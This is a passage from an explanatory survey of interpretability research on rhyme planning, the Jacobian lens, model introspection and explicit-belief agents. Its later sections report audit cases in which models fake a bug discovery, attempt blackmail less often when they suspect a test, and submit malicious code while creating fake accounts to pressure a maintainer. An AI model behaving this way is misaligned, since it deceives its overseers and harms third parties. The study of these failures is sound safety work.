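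They also suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green" at each position in the prompt, but the ending changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan.

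In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text and back. At the line break, its description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and took the difference, Δ. They then steered the model at the line break:

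h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change relative to the length of the original activation h. At a high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Neither rhymes with "grab it", so the model was following the edited plan even though this broke the rhyme.

The steering worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was imperfect. The result supports the part of the description about the rabbit but doesn't confirm the other details, some of which were made up.

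### Do other models plan their rhymes?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average over lines with another, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token. This changed the rhyme of the next line in almost all the models, and often changed the words leading up to the rhyme. They conclude that planning is universal, even in small models.

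However, the steering worked most consistently at the last word of the first line. Changing the activation there is close to changing the word itself. A model that did no planning, and used that word only when producing the rhyme, would respond the same way. The changes earlier in the line are better evidence of planning.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities by patching the last word and the line break individually. For example, they took a first line ending in "fright", copied in activations from the same line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results when they patched every layer at one position.

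| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used information at the line break. A probe could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest model of each family, but in two of these models patching the activation there had almost no effect, so they carried the information without using it. In control tests at the last word, Ma and Rui replaced the activation with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather, and almost never got the new rhyme.

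They also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Attention blocks contain many units called heads, and patching any single head had no measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the last word had almost no effect. Patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole activation at the best single layer. A researcher who tested heads only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of poems.

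*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four small open models. Steering worked at only one position, but this was at or next to the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break. Random features also had their largest effects there, because a change just before the output influences the next word most directly. An effect at a single position is therefore not by itself evidence of a plan. The size of the effect distinguished the intended steering from random features better than its position did. In one model, steering raised the probability of the chosen word to 0.85, while no random feature raised the word it favoured above 0.003.

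When Jacopin steered at the line break, the chosen word usually became the first word of the new line and the rhyme stayed the same. Replacing the entire activation there, at every layer, produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin describes this as limiting where the Haiku result applies rather than refuting it, because these models are far smaller and the features were found by a different method.

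*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The model's representation of a planned word must cause it to produce that word later and to write text that fits the word beforehand. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The smallest models always chose "a", and only models with at least 14 billion parameters were reliable.

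The same models met only half of the standard on couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line often changed the couplet's final word. But the words before it did not make the new rhyme easier to reach, so the models represented the required sound but did not lead up to it with earlier words.

### From one word to an agent's decision

The Sokoban studies explain many decisions of one small network. In language models, the clearest results concern a single word in a short text, and even these results differ between models. Hanna and Ameisen could examine features only in models of up to 14 billion parameters because their transcoders covered none larger, and few transcoders for larger models are publicly available. They suggest that attribution graphs could start from a direction that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request, but note that little work has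 tried this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied something somewhat closer to an agent's decision. In a toy setting, they edited a description of Opus 4.6's activations to change which responses the model expected to be rewarded. Such an expectation could affect many different actions, but a toy setting can't show how much it matters in ordinary work.

In the earlier example, a coding agent deletes a live database because it mistakes the database for a test copy. A researcher could run the task twice, changing only a line that identifies the database, and patch activations from one run into the other just before the deletion. The researcher wouldn't need to know in advance how the model represents a test copy. But the relevant information could be at any of thousands of tokens, in any layer, or in several places at once. The two runs would also soon differ in other ways, because an agent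 that recognises a live system reads different files and writes different commands. The researcher would then have to work out which of those differences had changed the decision.

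## Can a language model report the state it acts on?

A coding agent that deleted a live database might say, when asked why, that it mistook the database for a test copy. Its answer explains the deletion only if the state that led to the deletion also produced the answer. Plausibility doesn't show this, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any action, including one that another system took.

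Checking whether a model can report the state it acts on requires a way to read that state without relying on the model's own account. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that starts from the words a model could say and works back to the activations that would make it say them. The method builds on an older tool, the logit lens.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer scores its possible next tokens by multiplying the last layer's residual-stream vector by a fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step early:

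softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ, and "norm" is the rescaling the model always applies before its output. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the model would be most likely to output if it skipped the remaining layers.

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the last layer uses the first as the score for "left" and the second as the score for "right". A middle layer represents the tiger being on the left as (0, 2), so the logit lens gives "right" the higher score. If the later layers then swap the two numbers, the model will output "left".

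Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for what the later layers do. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, takes its name from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the last layer changes when one number in layer ℓ changes slightly. The method has three steps:

1. For one text, calculate how a small change to h_ℓ at position t would change the last layer's vector at position t and at every later position t′.
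2. Average these matrices over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 texts: J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ].
3. Multiply any new activation by this average, then finish as the logit lens does: softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

In the two-number example, J_ℓ swaps the entries. The activation (0, 2) becomes (2, 0), and the lens correctly ranks "left" first.

Golden's matrices also replace a model's later computation. They reproduce the output almost exactly, but they are valid for only one text. The J-lens is less accurate, but it uses a single matrix per layer that works on any text. Averaging across contexts removes the effects an activation has in only one context and keeps its general tendency to make the model say a certain word, now or later.

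*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens first gave fillers such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

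Another older method, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the steps before it. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, explains that this happens because a trained predictor learns everything that usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the model has not reached yet. A derivative, by contrast, measures the effect of a change too small to set off those further inferences.

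### The J-space

Before the rescaling, the score of a token w is the inner product of h_ℓ with the vector

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

where u_w is the token's row of W_U. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, averaged over contexts, a small step along v_w raises the token's score faster than an equally small step in any other direction. The vector therefore works both as a probe and as a steering vector, and it comes with a label.

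The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are endless ways to write an activation as a mixture of these vectors. Gurnee and colleagues allow only mixtures of the form

h ≈ Σ c_w v_w, with every c_w ≥ 0 and at most k of them above zero

where k is usually 25 or less. The set of all such mixtures is the J-space. The nearest mixture to an activation is its J-space part, and whatever is left over is the remainder. A sparse autoencoder also splits activations into a few directions, but it has to learn those directions, and then someone has to label them.

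In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main Anthropic model in the study, about 25 vectors were typically active in the middle layers and accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The readouts had little meaning in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they gave only the next token.

Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of animals, the readout included words for other animals that the list had not yet mentioned. When the listed words were unrelated, the readout included only about six of the words already read at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

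### Swapping what the model reports

In the first test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" was near the top of the readout. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors in the activation, so that 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", for example, would become 1 and 5. They left the rest of the activation unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

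This result is less surprising than it looks, because the method picks out the vectors that make the model say those words. To test whether some other representation of rugby would work equally well, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors without the lens. For example, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of such a vector accounted for only 6–7% of its variance. They then repeated the swap with the J-space part and the remainder separately, scaled to the same size.

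They ran a similar test on questions with an unstated middle step. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify a spider without naming it. Replacing the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The table includes a separate set of 90 questions, for which the researchers again built vectors for the middle step without the lens and split each vector into two parts.

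| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer ranked first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. When the remainder affected the answer, it did so mostly by changing the J-space in later layers, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers blocked those changes.

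The test of reports scaled both parts to the same size, so it compared their directions, not the amounts that the model normally carries. The J-space part holds only 6–7% of the variance, so the remainder is normally almost four times as long. The 59% and 5% therefore don't show how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

### Silent reasoning

In the spider experiment, swapping the middle step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, in which the vector for "ant" already contained some of the vector for "6" and the swap inserted the answer directly, with no second step of reasoning. If that explanation were right, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

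The readouts also followed the order of the calculation. For "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the readout in Opus 4.5 reached 21, then 42, then 49. In another test, the model continued a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". The lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme, and swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to suit the new rhyme, which is one of Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions for planning. The Qwen-3 models failed that condition.

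In one test, the model read that it had chosen A before and that the outcome had made it happy or sad, and it had to reply with A or B. At the end of the prompt, the readout contained words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the vectors for these words reversed the choice in both cases. This is close to the counterfactual that an explicit belief provides, although the content is a plan rather than a belief, and the prompt had already named both strategies.

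The model should also use a shared representation to answer many kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the same method produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the readout, as numbers often were. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match single tokens.

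### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" was in the readout during both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it.

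Sometimes the information appeared in the readout only when a question required it. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the readout while the model did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move its line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

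They also suppressed the J-space more generally by removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model still answered multiple-choice questions, judged sentiment and found answers in a passage about as well as before. On two-step questions, the strongest suppression reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

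### How close is this to an explicit belief?

The contents of the J-space have labels, and a programmer can change an item and see a sensible change in the answer, neither of which is usually true of a large network's activations. But the labels are words rather than statements, so a readout of "tiger", "left" and "open" doesn't show whether the tiger is on the left or the agent plans to open the left-hand door. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show how concepts fit together. It also names only concepts with a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some readouts make no sense to anyone.

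The lens also doesn't give degrees of belief. Its scores measure a tendency to say each word, and they add up to 1 only over the whole vocabulary. Averaging can hide a belief that leads to different words in different contexts. Suppose a model believes the tiger is on the left, so it says "left" when asked where the tiger is and "right" when asked which door is safe. If the texts behind the average contain both questions equally often, the lens scores "left" and "right" the same, however certain the model is.

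One experiment suggests that the middle layers may discard some uncertainty. It replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors. As the proportions of the blend changed, the activation in the early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. An agent in the tiger game needs to distinguish degrees of confidence, because it should listen again at 0.85 and open the door at 0.97. But a blended word differs from uncertain evidence about the world. A model could settle on one word and still represent its uncertainty about other things, as Llama did with the spread of a list of numbers.

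The largest gap is that most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. The J-space's contents can explain an answer about Spanish authors but not why the model continues in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, with enough training, a harmful behaviour could also become automatic and leave no trace in the readout. They have no general rule for predicting which tasks will use the J-space.

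Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the lens favours directions along which a small disturbance grows consistently as it passes through the network. They also studied a Bayes filter, the kind of belief update the tiger agent performs. When they changed the task to make its features more or less consistent in this sense, the lens's response changed as their theory predicted. A weak readout may therefore reflect how a belief travels through the network, not how strongly the network holds it. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, describe the readout as an average of expected future outputs, made up of predictions over a short horizon and a small number of concepts. Their modified lens was better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

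### The comparison with the brain

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness which holds that the brain consists of many specialised systems that work without awareness, and that a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a workspace all of these systems can use. Anthropic invited two of the theory's main developers, Dehaene and Naccache, to comment. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark in consciousness research because it gives their theory a mechanistic version that researchers can test. They find it most interesting that training produced the J-space without anyone designing it. They think it meets their first criterion for a conscious machine, that information becomes available for flexible use, but they see only preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring.

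They also list differences from the brain's workspace. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and a transformer has no activity of its own between inputs. The J-space holds 25 vectors, while people can usually hold only three or four items in mind, though the vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. In an early draft, they objected that nobody had shown information entering the J-space in the sudden, all-or-nothing way it enters the workspace in brains. Anthropic then added the experiment with blended countries, which partly met this objection.

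For reading beliefs, Gurnee and colleagues' most useful proposal is to test whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. There is little evidence on this so far. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to copy a sentence without thinking about a certain concept, the concept usually appeared in the readout anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the same model before its training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this cautiously, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure to follow it.

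Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this involves experience, and the answer does not affect whether the J-space can explain an action.

### Results on open models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They reproduced the multilingual experiments, but swapping concepts only weakly affected what the model reported. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, and Nanda says the cause could be mistakes in their setup or a weaker model.

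The two-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the answer always had a larger effect than swapping the middle step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vectors for France and Paris are closely related, a model can get from champagne to Paris without first identifying France, and swapping the countries changes the capital directly. Nanda thinks the timing results rule this out for Claude. Nanda is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives a rough view of it, with omissions and false positives.

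Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. The three also found that phrases meaning "what does this mean" often appeared after ambiguous sentences, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when they steered it against these phrases, it was more likely to miss the joke and praise the nutritional value of eggs. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a larger vocabulary of labels would reveal more of what a model is doing.

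The lens can be made from very little text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found that in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also processes images, a lens based on a single text was enough to show the difference between early and late layers. A lens based on 100 texts showed a pattern close to the one from 1,000. The website Neuronpedia now offers readouts for models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families.

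### Asking a model what it notices

Researchers with some access to a model's internal state can check whether its reports about itself are correct. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a vector for a concept to models' activations and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The models sometimes detected the injection and identified the concept. The technology news site VentureBeat puts the success rate at 20% and says some versions of the models claimed to detect thoughts when nobody had injected any. The models probably invented much of the detail in their reports. Lindsey called the test "hard mode" because the models' training had included no such task.

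Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with lens vectors. They added the vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, and the model later reported a thought about lightning. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in more than half of trials. They then switched off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at copying lens vectors from one position to another. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not lower it. The reports therefore depended on a specific route from the altered state to the answer.

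The researchers also started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought when they had injected nothing. The model's most likely choice of thought was an elephant. The claim of detection was false, but "elephant" had already been among the top words in the readout while the model was processing the question. The answer was wrong about where the thought came from, but the model may still have been reporting something in its activations.

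A model could correctly name an injected concept without detecting anything about its own state. Adding a vector for "lightning" makes the word "lightning" more likely, and a question about injected thoughts gives the model a place to use it. Gurnee and colleagues partly address this possibility by pointing out that the word did not appear earlier in the answer. But the researchers wrote the opening of the answer, which claimed that the model had detected a thought, and the word has no natural place in that claim until the thought is named.

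In a better test, the injected vector doesn't favour the correct answer. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also identified the stronger of two injections with 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities fell to chance when the injection was in a later layer. The paper attributes this to how attention carries the signal between positions and how the residual stream recovers from the disturbance.

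These results show that a model can detect some changes to its own state. They are weaker evidence that it can report a belief it formed in the ordinary way, because an injected vector is unusual and often large. Explaining how it reached a result is harder still. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little resemblance to the method it had used. They compare this with people, who also invent explanations for their own choices.

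### Written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people use this text more than any other record to explain an agent's decisions. On difficult tasks, the written reasoning is part of the calculation. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school maths problems if it could write down its steps than if it had to answer directly. A written number can apparently replace one the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations. Nanda argues that this is why written reasoning is so useful for monitoring, and that it will become less useful as models learn to do more steps without writing them down.

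However, things a model doesn't write down can still affect its answer. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, another AI system gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported imaginary progress in interpretability. At one position in the search results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests the model took the results as an attempt to manipulate it, although its reply didn't mention any suspicion.

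In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model's reasoning turned towards this plan, and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. Because the researchers chose these examples, the examples don't show how often the lens reveals something the text leaves out, or how often it gives a false alarm.

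In a more systematic comparison, Sonnet 4.5 chose between options with no obvious right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. The researchers then wrote the beginning of a new answer that committed it to the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more so than when they committed it to its preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, so someone who read only the argument would have misjudged its preference.

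Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a silent belief affects behaviour. They used a version of the blackmail test in which natural language autoencoders had revealed unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6. In 71% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", only 3% of runs mentioned a test, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

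This seems to show that the model behaved well partly because it believed it was in a test. But Nanda points out that removing these vectors also makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is a test. Its later reasoning depends on what it has already written, so the missing statement alone could have caused the change. To separate the two effects, researchers could remove the vectors but insert the statement, or leave the vectors alone and delete the statement. Even with the vectors removed, the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

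### When reports and actions come apart

If reports and actions draw on the same state, training a model to give different reports should change its actions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with thoughts about honesty and other principles. They never trained it on the tasks themselves. They then gave it transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked it to summarize the progress without asking it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed 176 lens vectors for words connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same vectors had no effect on the original model.

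The experiment is good evidence that what a model would say and what it does can share a cause. But after such training, a model may say it values honesty because its developers taught it to say so, and the same training may have made the statement true. The match between what it says and what it does would then not show that the model can observe itself.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much a model's report can differ from the state it acts on. In July 2026, the institute was testing AI agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that the institute had switched off some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

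AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October. The model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

One possibility is that the model represented the harm during the attack but gave it too little weight, as if the penalty in the tiger game were set too low. Another is that the harm played no part in the attack. The question about harm came in a separate conversation, and asking it could have brought the information into use, as happened with the length of a line. The model may also have read that the target was real without believing it. The model's answer is consistent with all three possibilities, but a developer would need a different remedy for each.

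Examining the activations during the replays could help separate these explanations. If words for harm were present just before the attack, and strengthening them stopped it, the model had probably given the harm too little weight. If "fake" or "simulation" was present instead, the model probably did not believe the warning. Finding neither would be weaker evidence, because the lens misses most of what a model computes.

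Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Their behaviour alone can't show whether they gave more weight to the harm or acted more carefully because they suspected a test.

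## Would an agent built on explicit beliefs be easier to explain?

All the methods so far are attempts to find out what an already trained network believes. The alternative is to build an agent whose beliefs are readable from the start. The tiger agent shows that this works in a very small world, where its belief, its values and its rule for choosing are all labelled. It is less clear how much of the explanation would still hold in a larger world, or if the agent had to learn how the world works.

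### The case for active inference

Some supporters of active inference, a framework from neuroscience, think that it would survive. An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over world states and observations. Albarracin and colleagues describe its main parts:

- a likelihood and transition probabilities, which correspond to the observation and transition functions of a POMDP;
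- a prior, which is the agent's belief before it observes anything;
- preferences, which the agent also stores as a probability distribution, with high probabilities for the outcomes it wants.

The agent updates its belief from its observations, then gives each possible plan a score called the expected free energy. The lower the score, the more likely the agent is to choose the plan. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, split the score into two terms:

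G(plan) = D_KL[ P(s | plan) ‖ P*(s) ] + E[ H(P(o | s)) ]

The first term, risk, measures how far the states the agent predicts, P(s | plan), are from the distribution it prefers, P*(s). Suppose the agent prefers to find a reward behind 99% of the doors it opens and a tiger behind 1%. With a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has a risk of

0.97 ln(0.97 / 0.99) + 0.03 ln(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ 0.013

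With a belief of 0.85, the risk is 0.277, about 21 times as high.

The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe if it knew the world state. Listening with 85% accuracy has an ambiguity of 0.42, and listening with 65% accuracy has 0.65. If two plans differ only in this respect, the agent prefers the one with the more accurate sensor.

The agent's beliefs and preferences are separate, so anyone can change one and recalculate the choice. Albarracin and colleagues argue that, "at one level", an explicit generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because people have direct access to the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. They also propose adding higher layers that take the lower layers' beliefs as data, so that the agent can report the reasons for its decisions.

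However, their paper proposes an architecture and does not test it. All seven authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops such systems. The paper also says that auditors of these agents would need to be fluent in this kind of model. For everyone else, it suggests that a large language model could translate the agent's beliefs into ordinary language. That translation could be wrong, as the descriptions from natural language autoencoders often are, but here an auditor could at least compare it with the stored belief.

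It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from active inference itself. Da Costa and colleagues show that any reward-trained agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with some "implicit" prediction and preference models. As with Savage's theorem, describing an agent this way does not show that it contains those models. An agent is readable because its designers wrote the models down, as they also do for a POMDP planner.

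### A belief too large to read

The tiger agent's belief is a single number, but a belief about thirty yes-or-no facts has to cover 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, world states. A table with one probability for each state would take about 4 gigabytes. A full table of transition probabilities would need more than a billion billion entries for each action.

Designers can factor the belief into thirty separate probabilities, as trained transformers tend to do, but this loses any connections between the facts. Suppose a coding agent's evidence makes it equally likely that the database is live with no backup or a test copy with a backup. The correct probability that deleting it would destroy live data with no backup is 0.5. A factored belief stores 0.5 for "live" and 0.5 for "no backup", and multiplying them gives 0.25. The agent therefore underestimates the danger by half, even though both stored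 numbers are correct and easy to read.

The designers also choose which world states to include. Suppose the tiger agent's microphone is broken and always reports a sound from the left. If the designers left this possibility out, the agent will treat each report as new evidence. After five reports, its belief that the tiger is on the left will be 0.9998, although it has learned nothing about where the tiger is.

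This belief would still correctly explain why the agent opened the right-hand door. An investigator could also look through the list of world states and see that none included a broken microphone, which would be much harder with an ordinary network. Making beliefs explicit therefore makes some mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't ensure that the beliefs are true.

### When the belief is clear but the action is not

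People can also read an agent's belief and still not understand its action. With ten steps left, the tiger agent has three actions and two possible observations at each step, which allows about 60 million different sequences. The value of listening at this point summarises all of them. Someone who knows that the belief is 0.97 still can't see why listening again is worthwhile without following at least some of those sequences. For the same reason, Kraske and colleagues had to compare the robot's policy with a user's proposed route instead of just displaying the robot's belief.

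Researchers who study human-robot teams describe this as a practical problem. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017) write that behaviour based on a POMDP may be optimal but is "often impenetrable to human teammates". People may then stop using the robot, or rely on it when they shouldn't. In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) add that the problem gets worse when the robot can learn.

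Wang, Pynadath and Hill, in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, cite studies in which hand-written explanations kept teams working effectively even though the automated system sometimes made mistakes. Existing algorithms for producing explanations could not make a robot's reasoning about probabilities clear enough, so the researchers began generating explanations directly from the robot's partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) compares several kinds of automatically generated explanation.

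In this research, the main tests of an explanation are trust and team performance. These are sensible goals for a team, but they differ from understanding a decision. If a robot reports that it is 97% sure, a person may rely on it to the right degree without knowing why 97% was enough to act on or what would have changed the decision.

### Learned models lose their labels

An agent that has to learn its transition and observation probabilities may end up with an explicit probability distribution whose variables have no names.

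*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) summarises the mathematical reason. If observations depend non-linearly on hidden variables, it is generally impossible to recover the true variables from the observations alone. Suppose a machine's readings depend on temperature and pressure, which vary independently, each with a standard normal distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that are also independent and have the same distribution. A model could store the mixtures, rotate them back whenever it makes a prediction, and match the data just as well.

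This is the same problem of free coordinates that the agent's explicit beliefs were supposed to prevent. Extra information can solve it. For example, an experimenter who changes only the temperature can see which variable responds.

The agent that Igl and colleagues built for POMDPs has a belief that is explicit in form but unlabelled. It keeps a weighted set of guesses about the world state and updates the set after each observation, much as a Bayesian agent would. But each guess is a learned vector, so a researcher would still need a probe to find out where the agent's belief places the tiger.

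Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in active inference, which specifies how an agent should act once it has a generative model, but not which representations an intelligent agent needs. They suggest building part of the model from deep neural networks, which would bring back unlabelled numbers.

### Teaching a network the correct belief

Designers can also keep the network and train it to output a labelled belief. Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, did this for agents that learn from reward in a simulator. The simulator calculates the correct belief b at every step. The network has an extra output, b̂, which it trains to match b, so the total loss becomes

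L⁺ = L + H(b, b̂), where H(b, b̂) = −Σₛ b(s) log b̂(s)

L is the usual loss for learning from reward. The second term is smallest when b̂ equals b. After training, the agent works from its history of actions and observations and no longer needs the correct belief.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks in which an agent must reach a goal using very noisy sensors, and on two in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. The table shows average total rewards. The planner in the last column works directly with the POMDP.

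| Task | Network using history | Same network, also trained to output the belief | Network given the correct belief | POMDP planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Hallway-2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Four rocks | 7.8 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| Five rocks | 6.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 19.2 |

They also designed three tasks that a robot finger had to solve by touch, such as grasping the top plate of a stack without knowing its height. Only the network trained to output beliefs reached a perfect success rate on all three in simulation. It then succeeded every time on a physical robot without further training.

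Surprisingly, networks that received the correct belief as input did much worse on the touch tasks. Those tasks gave a reward only for complete success, so these networks had nothing to learn from until they succeeded by chance. A network that was also learning to output the belief could improve before its first success. Training the networks that received the belief to output it as well closed about half of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that a long list of probabilities is also an awkward input for a network.

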